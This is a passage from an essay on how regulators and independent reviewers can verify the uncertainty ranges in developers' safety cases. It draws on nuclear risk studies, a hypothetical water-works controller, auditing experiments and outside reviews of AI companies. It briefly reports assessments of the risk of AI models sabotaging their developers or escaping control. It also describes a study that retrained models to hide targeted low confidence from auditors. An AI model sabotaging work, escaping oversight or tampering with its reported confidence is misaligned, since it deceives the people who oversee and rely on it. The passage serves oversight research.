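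A reasonable case for using the mean is that the top of a range depends on the least likely possibilities, which experts know least about, and one eccentric opinion can raise it a lot. But the mean can hide a serious disagreement, and it depends on weights that are just as hard to justify. Nuclear regulators have decades of experience in reviewing ranges but much less in basing decisions on the top of one. A review process that works well enough for reactors may be too weak for AI, because a developer facing a limit on its upper probability has more to gain from a narrow range than a nuclear operator does.

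### Peer review by the industry

The review of an ordinary PRA is simpler than that of an earthquake study. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a standard that lists what a PRA must contain, including an account of its main uncertainties. The plant's owner arranges for a team of outside PRA specialists to compare the PRA with the standard and record where it falls short. If the owner then fixes the shortcomings or shows that they don't matter, it can use the PRA in an application under Regulatory Guide 1.200 without the NRC's staff examining the whole model in depth.

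The obvious objection is that the industry is reviewing itself. The reviewers often come from other nuclear operators or from consultancies that work for them, and a reviewer may be lenient in the hope of similar treatment when their own plant is reviewed. Defenders can reply that few people outside the industry understand these models well enough to find the mistakes, that the reviewers may not have worked on the PRA in question, and that the NRC can still audit any part of it. These are good replies to the suspicion that reviewers will overlook blunders, but they are less convincing about the width of the uncertainty ranges, because reviewers with the same training and consensus models may all find the same narrow range reasonable.

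The NRC has a partial safeguard in its own risk models of the operating plants, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, of which it had 67 in 2024. Its staff use them to judge how serious an incident or inspection finding was without relying on the owner's figures. If a SPAR model and the owner's model give different results, the staff can ask which assumption caused the difference. Matching results are less informative, because the SPAR models draw on information from the owners and use many of the same methods. A water regulator with its own model of the works might discover in this way that the developer had treated the dosing control and the alarm as independent, but only if its own modellers had not done the same.

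## What must be disclosed for an outsider to check the width?

A regulator without its own model depends on what the developer discloses. At the water works, the developer could submit a single page stating that e is 0.00005 and that the upper probability of harm is therefore 0.000051. A reviewer could quickly check the arithmetic but would not know why e isn't 0.001. The reviewer needs enough detail to rebuild the credal set, get the same upper probability without the developer's help, and see how it changes under different assumptions. The 1975 reactor study did not provide this, since even expert reviewers struggled to trace its calculations.

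### The disclosure record

Developers can understate their ignorance in several ways, and a reviewer needs different information to notice each of them.

| What the developer discloses | What a reviewer could find |
|---|---|
| The reference model and the data behind it | An optimistic best estimate, or test years that don't resemble real ones |
| Every hypothesis considered, with the reasons for each rejection | A known danger that the credal set leaves out |
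| Every independence assumption | A set that looks wide but has no width on the harm |
| The threshold or radius, the distance and period it refers to, and the date of the choice | A width chosen to fit the verdict |
| Each expert's judgement before pooling | A disagreement hidden by averaging or by dropping an outlier |
| Every width and every credal set tried | The most flattering of several attempts |
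| The upper probability of harm at every width, well past break-even | A plot that stops before the verdict changes |

Suppose the developer bases its set on 2,000 clean test years and a plausibility threshold of 0.82. A reviewer who sees only the threshold might take it for an odd technical preference. If the record shows that the developer first tried 0.15 and 0.5, the reviewer can work out that these gave upper probabilities of about 1 in 1,050 and 1 in 2,900, and that only the third attempt passed. If the data also show that half the test years came from a simulator that never included a flood, the reviewer can drop those years. With the remaining 1,000, even a threshold of 0.82 gives an upper probability of about 1 in 5,000, twice the harm limit.

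The reasons for rejecting a hypothesis can matter as much as the list. A developer might write that it left out stuck chlorine sensors because no sensor stuck in 2,000 simulated years. A reviewer who knew that the simulator couldn't make a sensor stick would see that this reason was worthless. The list can't include dangers that nobody thought of, but an outsider who reads it may think of one.

The hardest item to verify is the list of widths tried, because a developer can leave out its failed attempts and an outsider may never learn of them. Automatic logs would help, but an engineer can also try a width by hand, which the logs would not record. This is one reason to make the developer fix the width in advance.

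### Fixing the width before the verdict

Analysts with the same data and no obvious stake in the answer often disagree. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave one claim from each of 100 published studies, with the original data, to at least five independent analysts. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. All the analysts supported the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. For each of the other 66, someone who disliked the published conclusion could have asked the same analysts and reported only a result that did not support it.

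Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since analysts who rated their own expertise highly were no more likely to match the original results. Experimental results were more robust than observational ones, so an engineer with good pump records may have less freedom than a social scientist. But an engineer deciding how often an alarm and a dosing control fail together has few records to limit the choice.

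Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different sponsors. Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded but in only one of three others. Across the sample, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Oostrom attributes most of this gap to unpublished trials and found no evidence that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths to favour their own drugs. A reviewer who examined one published trial might therefore have found nothing wrong with it. Similarly, if a developer built five defensible credal sets and submitted only the narrowest, a reviewer might find nothing wrong with that set.

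AI companies have benefited from a similar practice. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of the ranking, names Meta, Google and Amazon as key beneficiaries. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real ranking showed that a company could gain even by submitting identical versions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) suggests that whoever runs a ranking could ask developers how many candidates they had and request a record of how they fixed the list before seeing any results. A regulator could request the same information about credal sets.

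Many leading medical journals have gone further since 2005 by requiring researchers to register a trial publicly before they enrol the first patient. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, examined 10,120 results from 4,810 drug trials. Among trials registered late, the number of results jumped at the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that researchers had adjusted their analyses or withheld disappointing results. Trials registered on time showed no such jump. The difference remained when Decker and Ottaviani allowed for differences between sponsors, although researchers who register on time may be more careful in other ways. Oostrom also found that sponsorship made less difference after the journals introduced their rule.

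Registration may achieve little if it is vague. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, studied 15,992 test results from 314 articles on economics experiments. Of these studies, 83 had been registered in advance, but only 44 of those had a detailed analysis plan. Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that registration alone reduced manipulation or selective publication, but studies with a detailed plan showed fewer signs of both. They warn that the benefit might shrink if plans became compulsory, since researchers who now write them voluntarily may be unusual.

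A developer that registers only its intention to use a credal set commits itself to very little. It would also need to register the threshold, the rule for deciding which test years are comparable, the experts, the method for combining their opinions, and the conditions under which it may change any of these.

Registering the width before testing works better for a set based on relative likelihood than for the contamination model, where the developer knows the verdict as soon as it picks e. With relative likelihood, a developer that registers a threshold of 0.15 before testing knows that it will need about 19,000 clean years, and it can't switch to 0.82 after 2,000 clean years. It could still register 0.82 at the start, because it can calculate the break-even threshold for n planned test years as exp(−0.0001n). But it would have to defend that threshold, and the regulator could object before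 anyone had paid for the tests.

Developers must also be able to revise the credal set. If an engineer discovers halfway through the work that the alarm can fail in a new way, the set should be widened. The American trials registry lets researchers edit their entries at any time and keeps every version, but displays the latest most prominently. For a safety verdict, the reviewer should see the first version next to the last, with the date of each change, the reason for it and its effect on the upper probability of harm.

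### How good is each assumption?

A complete record could list hundreds of assumptions, so a reviewer has to know where to start. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, offer seven rules for what they call sensitivity auditing. The title comes from an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner, and they think modellers sometimes use mathematics the same way. Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs. A sensitivity auditor also questions the ranges the modellers chose for those inputs, looks for unstated assumptions, and asks whether the model addresses the right question.

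One of the rules is to check whether anyone has understated the uncertainty in the inputs to keep the output usable. Saltelli and colleagues quote the economist Edward Leamer, who considered a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions was wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. At the water works, assuming an e of 0.00005 gives a useful answer but is hard to believe, while an e of 0.01 is easy to believe but rules out every controller.

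The auditor can show how well founded a number is with the NUSAP notation, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz introduced in 1990. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Spread is the margin of error, and assessment is an expert judgement of how reliable the number is. Pedigree describes how people arrived at the number, with scores on several five-point scales. One scale runs from a large sample of direct measurements down to crude speculation, and another from a comparison with independent measurements down to no check at all.

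Suppose the developer assumes that the alarm fails at most 5 per cent of the time when the dosing control has failed. The evidence for this figure would score very low, because hardly anyone has seen the dosing control fail. The evidence for the pumps' failure rate would score much higher, because it comes from years of maintenance records. Both figures appear in the world model only as numbers, so a reader would have no reason, from the world model alone, to trust one less than the other.

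Saltelli and colleagues describe an audit of this kind in the Netherlands. The government had asked a national health institute, RIVM, how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical association between the two was causal. RIVM estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 cases a year. A team led by De Jong later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of which RIVM had not stated in its report. At a workshop that included RIVM's own experts, participants completed the list, ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result, and scored their pedigree.

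The assumptions that mattered most had the weakest pedigree. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all was first on the list. If they don't, the number of extra cases is zero, which is outside RIVM's narrow range. The institute had only done what the government asked, but a reader who saw the range without that condition would have badly misunderstood how much anyone knew. The workshop also found that the most troublesome assumptions were made before RIVM's own calculation began, in figures borrowed from other disciplines. The record for a credal set should therefore trace borrowed figures back to their source. If the developer took the alarm's failure rate from the manufacturer's brochure, a reviewer needs to know how the manufacturer tested it.

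Laes, Meskens and van der Sluijs (2011), in *On the contribution of external cost calculations to energy system governance*, applied a similar procedure to a European estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident. They listed 30 steps and assumptions, asked stakeholders to pick the six most contentious, and presented these to a panel of stakeholders and experts. The panel generally found the six not very plausible.

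In this kind of audit, an outsider can also question the structure of a model. Saltelli and colleagues describe the case of Yucca Mountain, the proposed American store for radioactive waste. The safety model consisted of 286 smaller models, and the modellers assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Although this range was fiftyfold, researchers later found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a speed of around three metres a year, about 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, but a model with cracks would have been more realistic. If they had been required to list "cracked rock" as a rejected hypothesis and give a reason, a geologist could have objected much earlier.

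A pedigree score doesn't determine how wide the credal set should be. A reviewer who gives the alarm assumption the lowest score still has to decide whether c could be as high as 0.2 or 0.9. The scores are also opinions, and a panel friendly to the developer could award generous ones. They are most useful with a sensitivity analysis, which shows which of the low-scoring assumptions strongly affect the verdict and so should be debated first.

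### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Developers have two good reasons to object to disclosing all this. A competitor could use the record to copy a world model that may have cost millions to build. The record could also help an attacker. For example, someone who wanted to poison the town could learn from it that one power cut would disable both the dosing control and the alarm. A similar record for an AI system that might help people to make biological weapons could be even more dangerous.

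Demands for disclosure can also be used to obstruct. Saltelli and colleagues mention critics who thought a 2006 American proposal on risk assessment was really meant to bog regulators down in the name of transparency. They also cite the tobacco industry's success in exaggerating doubts about the harm from smoking. The company that now runs the water works could similarly demand ever more detail about its replacement. A fixed list of what the developer must disclose gives some protection against this.

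The secrecy problem is easier if different people see different parts of the record. The public could see the threshold, the date when the developer chose it, the number of sets it tried and the curve of harm against width. Reviewers bound by confidentiality could see everything. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the public version could be misleading even if every figure in it was correct, because it would omit the hypotheses and independence assumptions. Those are the most sensitive parts of the record, and they are also where a developer can most easily make a set look wide while giving it no width on the harm.

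Cryptography can help verify the dates. A developer can publish a short code calculated from its full record without revealing the contents. If the developer later shows the record to a reviewer, the reviewer can recalculate the code and confirm that the record hasn't changed since the code was published. However, a developer could publish codes for ten records with ten different widths and reveal only one record, so the regulator would have to count the codes and insist on seeing every record.

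### Testing a model without seeing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else about that information. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) use such proofs in *Confidential Guardian* to check a model's confidence, because a company could exaggerate its model's uncertainty. For example, a lender that wants to avoid certain customers could train its model to report low confidence about them, then send them through a slow manual review instead of openly refusing them.

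Rabanser and colleagues first showed that this is easy to do. They retrained models to give the right answer with low confidence for a chosen group. In one test, the group was people under 35 with poor credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's overall accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have noticed nothing. The retraining was detectable in the gap between confidence and accuracy for this group. The model was only about 60 per cent confident in its predictions, but about 94 per cent of them were right.

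The auditor looks for this mismatch using reference cases with known answers. The company commits itself cryptographically to one model, then proves that it ran that model on every case. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and proves that in each bin the average confidence is within an agreed tolerance of the share of correct answers. The auditor learns whether the model passed but nothing about how it works.

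The tampering raised the calibration error on all five datasets that Rabanser and colleagues tried. For a model that predicted people's ages from photographs, the average error rose from about 7 to 17 percentage points when they lowered the model's confidence in its predictions for white men. For the loan model, it rose from 0.9 to 2.9 points, and to 11 points in the bin where they had put the targeted applicants. The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan applicant but an estimated five and a half minutes per photograph, so 1,000 photographs would take almost four days. The test becomes unreliable if the reference cases include too few people from the targeted group. Failing the test doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

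Rabanser and colleagues designed the test to catch exaggerated ignorance, but it measures mismatches in both directions, so it could also catch a model that is too confident about common events. It would be of little use for a rare harm. Suppose the water-works model puts the chance of a release at 1 in a million a year when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. That error is about 0.1 percentage points, which is smaller than the loan model's average error of 0.9 points before anyone tampered with it.

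The auditor also can't learn from the test which hypotheses the developer considered. A world model that omits stuck sensors could be perfectly calibrated on every reference day when the sensors worked. In principle, a developer could use another zero-knowledge proof to show that a hidden credal set keeps the upper probability of harm below the limit. But that set might leave out the main danger, so somebody the developer doesn't control still has to read the list of hypotheses.

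### What AI laws ask for

The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that make the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for such companies have applied since 2 August 2025. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

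Each company must write a framework that explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and justifies its criteria. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. This is close to asking for a width and its basis, but the width is for a date, and a safety verdict needs a width for the probability of harm.

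Some of the code's other rules would suit a disclosure record. A company that changes its framework must log the change with a version number, a date and a reason. Companies must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it, which resembles the two levels of access suggested for the water works. The timing rule is weaker, because a company can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before the model goes on the market, when it may already have seen many test results. Companies must also develop scenarios of how each serious risk could arise, but the code requires only an "appropriate" number and level of detail. A reviewer would want to know which scenarios a company had considered and dropped.

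The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers of frontier models to publish their own framework. They must also update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). The act's effective date was 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. Neither law limits the upper probability of harm, so a developer has no break-even width to report. It could describe a risk as low without giving a figure that an outsider could recalculate.

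Uncertainty can still affect decisions under such rules. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has drafted an example framework that a hypothetical company might adopt under the EU code. The company would compare its risk assessment with the risk levels defined in its framework, and apply a safety margin that depends on how uncertain it is. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, but it gives the company the same incentive as the developer of the water-works controller. If more uncertainty requires a larger margin, the company can release its model sooner by reporting less uncertainty. An outsider would need the record behind the reported uncertainty to tell whether the smaller margin was justified.

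## Who should review the width, and what should they do?

Even a complete disclosure record is of little use until somebody competent examines it. At the water works, a reviewer must find out whether the developer had good grounds for leaving out the distributions under which the controller fails. The reviewer must also be free to announce the answer, and that freedom depends on who appoints and pays them.

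### Rebuilding the set

The reviewer can begin by recalculating the upper probability of harm from the developer's data, without using the developer's software. This requires little judgement and catches plain mistakes, such as the groundwater error the Lewis panel found in the reactor study. If the figures match, the reviewer knows only that the answer follows from the developer's assumptions.

Some of those assumptions came from experts, so the reviewer should question the experts again, separately and without the developer present. Suppose the developer dropped the third engineer, who put the yearly probability of a release at 1 in 5,000. If that engineer once saw a power cut silence an alarm at another works, the estimate belongs in the credal set and the controller fails, but if the engineer misread the question, the developer was right to drop it. The reviewer should also consult a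 few experts whom the developer didn't pick, since the choice of experts alone can make a range too narrow.

A second team can then build its own credal set from the same data without seeing the developer's. If it gets an upper probability of 1 in 3,000 where the developer got 1 in 20,000, the regulator should ask which distributions the second team included that the developer left out, rather than average the two figures.

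The two teams' lists of dangers also give a rough idea of how many dangers both have missed. Suppose the developer lists 20 ways in which unsafe water could get out, the second team lists 16, and 8 are on both lists. The second team found 8 of the developer's 20, or 40 per cent. If its 16 are also 40 per cent of all the dangers, there are 40 in total. The teams have named 28 between them, so 12 would be missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same dangers, which is likely if they trained in the same discipline.

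### Searching for a distribution that breaks the bound

The reviewer can also try to refute the bound directly by looking for a distribution outside the developer's set that the evidence does not exclude and that puts the probability of harm above the bound. One such distribution would refute the bound, because the bound was supposed to hold for every distribution the evidence allows.

The developer who chose an e of 0.00005 states a bound of about 1 in 20,000. If its evidence is the 2,000 clean test years, the reviewer can calculate how well higher rates of release fit the same record:

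| Yearly rate of releases | Compared with the harm limit | Share of the best model's likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | At the limit | 82% |
| 1 in 5,000 | Twice the limit | 67% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Five times the limit | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Ten times the limit | 14% |
| 1 in 500 | Twenty times the limit | 2% |

A rate of 1 in 1,000 has about 14 per cent of the best model's likelihood, so the test years don't rule it out. A developer who excludes it must give another reason. A plausibility threshold of 0.15 would narrowly exclude it, but the controller still fails at that threshold.

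The reviewer's case is stronger if it includes a mechanism that would make both devices fail together. Suppose one kind of power cut disables both the dosing control and the alarm, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and is the only thing that disables either device. Each device then fails as often as in the reference model, so the separate test records fit this case too, but the probability of a release is 1 in 1,000 a year.

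The developer might reply that the dosing control failed twice during the tests and the alarm sounded both times. This shows that they don't always fail together, but the alarm could still fail half the time. If it did, it would sound both times by luck in one case out of four, and the rate of releases would be 1 in 2,000. A better reply would be that the alarm has its own battery. The reviewer can have an electrician check the battery, which is more productive than arguing about whether 0.82 is a reasonable threshold.

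Without some rules, the reviewer's objections would always succeed, because nobody can exclude a danger that left no trace in 2,000 years but will strike tomorrow. The regulator should therefore decide in advance how much likelihood a rival distribution must keep, and whether the reviewer must describe a mechanism. Requiring a mechanism would prevent frivolous objections, but it would also rule out objections about causes nobody has thought of, which only a general allowance such as e can cover.

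The bound may still be wrong even if the reviewer finds no omitted dangers. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer left out a serious danger, and that the reviewer would find such an omission 80 per cent of the time. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the set omits a serious danger is still 1 in 6. A second, equally good reviewer who also finds nothing would reduce it to 1 in 26, but only if the two reviewers' oversights are independent.

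### The auditors of Gujarat

A reviewer who depends on the developer for work has a reason not to check too carefully. The best evidence on how to change this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. There were safeguards on paper: the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking all the readings at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors evidently often skipped some of them.

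Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement in a two-year experiment on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to check 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

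Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal standard in 29 per cent of audits, often by giving a reading just below it. Duflo and colleagues note in a summary of the study that auditors reported 7 per cent of plants breaking the standard for particulate matter, when 59 per cent did. The new arrangement made false reports of compliance 80 per cent less likely. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

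Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A reputation for leniency remains valuable if factories still choose their auditors, even with back-checks, and an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe if nobody checks the readings.

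### When no instrument can check the answer

Random assignment and central payment would work for credal sets too, because neither requires anyone to know the right width. A water regulator could charge every applicant a fee, pay reviewers from a common fund and choose each reviewer at random. The developer then couldn't dismiss a reviewer who found a refuting distribution.

Back-checks are harder to copy, because nobody can measure whether e should be 0.00005 the way an engineer can remeasure a chimney's smoke. The regulator could have a second reviewer repeat a random fifth of the reviews, but this would measure agreement, not accuracy. If reviewers' pay depended on agreement, they would earn the most by writing what a typical colleague would write, and would lose money by raising an unusual but correct objection.

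Planted errors might work better. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could take an old credal set, remove five known dangers, and send it to a reviewer among the genuine applications. If the reviewer finds four of the five, the regulator has a rough basis for a figure such as the 80 per cent in the earlier calculation. That figure would probably be too high, because somebody had already thought of the planted dangers, and dangers nobody has thought of are harder to find.

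The Gujarat auditors' errors were also cruder, because an auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows that the report is unfounded. Better incentives can stop this, but a reviewer who shares the developer's overconfidence will sincerely approve a narrow set, whoever pays the fee. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is a strong reason to take the choice of reviewer away from the developer, but it offers little help with blind spots that reviewers and developers share.

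### Outside reviews of AI companies

AI developers mostly state their risk claims in words, not as credal sets, but outsiders have begun to review these claims using confidential evidence. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, written answers to questions and interviews with staff. METR agreed with the overall assessment. When it reviewed the sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether the stated reasons were good and whether the missing passages were material. A reviewer of a credal set could publish a similar opinion on hypotheses withheld from the public.

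METR had much more access in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

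One result was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The review also found something close to an understated width. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess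 but left out the possibility that the guess was too low, an omission that someone with only the public version could not have noticed.

METR was more open about its own uncertainty. On its main measure, it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But under other reasonable ways of analysing the data, the estimate itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who saw only the confidence interval would have ruled out 1.1.

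Readers have to take much of this on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, reveal that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Those are sensible minimum terms for reviewing a credal set too, but they don't ensure that the public learns why a reviewer was persuaded.

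OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo has six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

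That last rule would matter a great deal at the water works, where an engineer might tell the reviewer about the thresholds the team tried before settling on 0.82. If the developer had kept no record of them and declined to confirm the engineer's account, the reviewer could report only that the developer had refused to confirm something.

Two months earlier, Apollo Research had proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them, which resembles the search for a refuting distribution. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI companies are ready for this. She argues that they don't make structured claims that anyone could cleanly test, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. Talk of "auditing" is therefore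 premature, and the public would be relying on judgements it can't inspect.

A credal set would meet part of Cotra's objection, because a stated bound is a definite claim that a single distribution can refute. But someone would first have to write down a believable set of distributions for an AI system's behaviour, which is much harder than doing so for pumps and alarms. Until then, a reviewer can at least ask a developer which possibilities it considered and what evidence made it dismiss each one.

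### Who would appoint the reviewers?

In all these cases, the developer decided whether to give the reviewer access. This arrangement can fail without anyone noticing, because a review that happens only on request will tend not to happen when nobody wants to know the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

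Government institutes avoid one part of this problem. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, so it doesn't need developers' fees. But it has relied on agreements with developers for access, and a tester that relies on such agreements has to stay on reasonable terms with the developers.

Other proposals would make auditing a profession. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to work out how. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against standards. It also proposes a scale of assurance levels to show how much an auditor was able to check. Fortune (2026) reported that the lowest level is similar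 to the external testing labs already allow. For a credal set, an auditor at a low level might only repeat the calculation, while one at a high level would question the experts and see every set the developer had tried.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out principles for American legislation that would make outside review compulsory. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei argues that voluntary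 measures can't be enough because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public.

Critics object to the plan for nearly opposite reasons. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it regulatory capture, according to an Axios report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). On this view, the leading companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The worry has some basis, since eleven weeks of visits from specialists would burden a firm of thirty people much more than a large company. A regulator could reduce that burden by scaling the review to the danger of the system and the fees to the firm's revenue.

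Others fear that the companies will capture their reviewers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these staff. He adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers.

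Gyges is right about authority, and the Gujarat experiment supports him on one further point. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs access, which Anthropic can withdraw, so METR could benefit from a reputation for being easy to work with, just as an auditor can benefit from a reputation for leniency. METR has shown little sign of leniency, since it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and criticised the wording on speed. But nobody can compare its reports with those of a reviewer whom Anthropic didn't choose. The comparison with banks is also less reassuring than Amodei suggests, because the German banks underestimated defaults with models that their supervisors had approved.

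Licensing alone wouldn't solve this either. Gujarat's auditors already had licences they could lose, and many still filed false reports. If Congress adopts Amodei's plan, it will matter a good deal whether the company or the government picks the licensed tester.

Reviewers can be drawn by lot only if there are enough of them. Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms in the first year, while OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on METR. Independence is also hard to maintain in such a small field. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but the hope of a job or a takeover can also compromise an evaluator's independence.

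More money could enlarge the pool of reviewers. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consultancy, each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or report, and no settled way of funding them. If the money reaches reviewers through the companies they review, it will increase their number without making them independent. A common fund would be better, even if the same companies had to pay into it.

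New reviewers will help less if they all come from the same few laboratories and have the same ideas about what could go wrong. A regulator could reserve a place on each panel for somebody from another field, such as an engineer who has reviewed nuclear risk studies. That person might not understand how a language model works, but would probably ask early whether two safeguards could fail together. The regulator could also pay one reviewer to look for a refuting distribution, with a bonus if a neutral panel accepts it. That reviewer would find it easier to raise an awkward objection because doing so would be part of the job.

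The prospects for compulsory review in the United States are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Unless a law changes this, developers can keep choosing which outside evaluators to admit and what those evaluators may publish.

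## Should a regulator prescribe a minimum width?

A regulator that can't rely on independent reviewers could set a minimum width itself instead of leaving the choice to developers. At the water works, it could refuse to consider any application with an e below a published figure.

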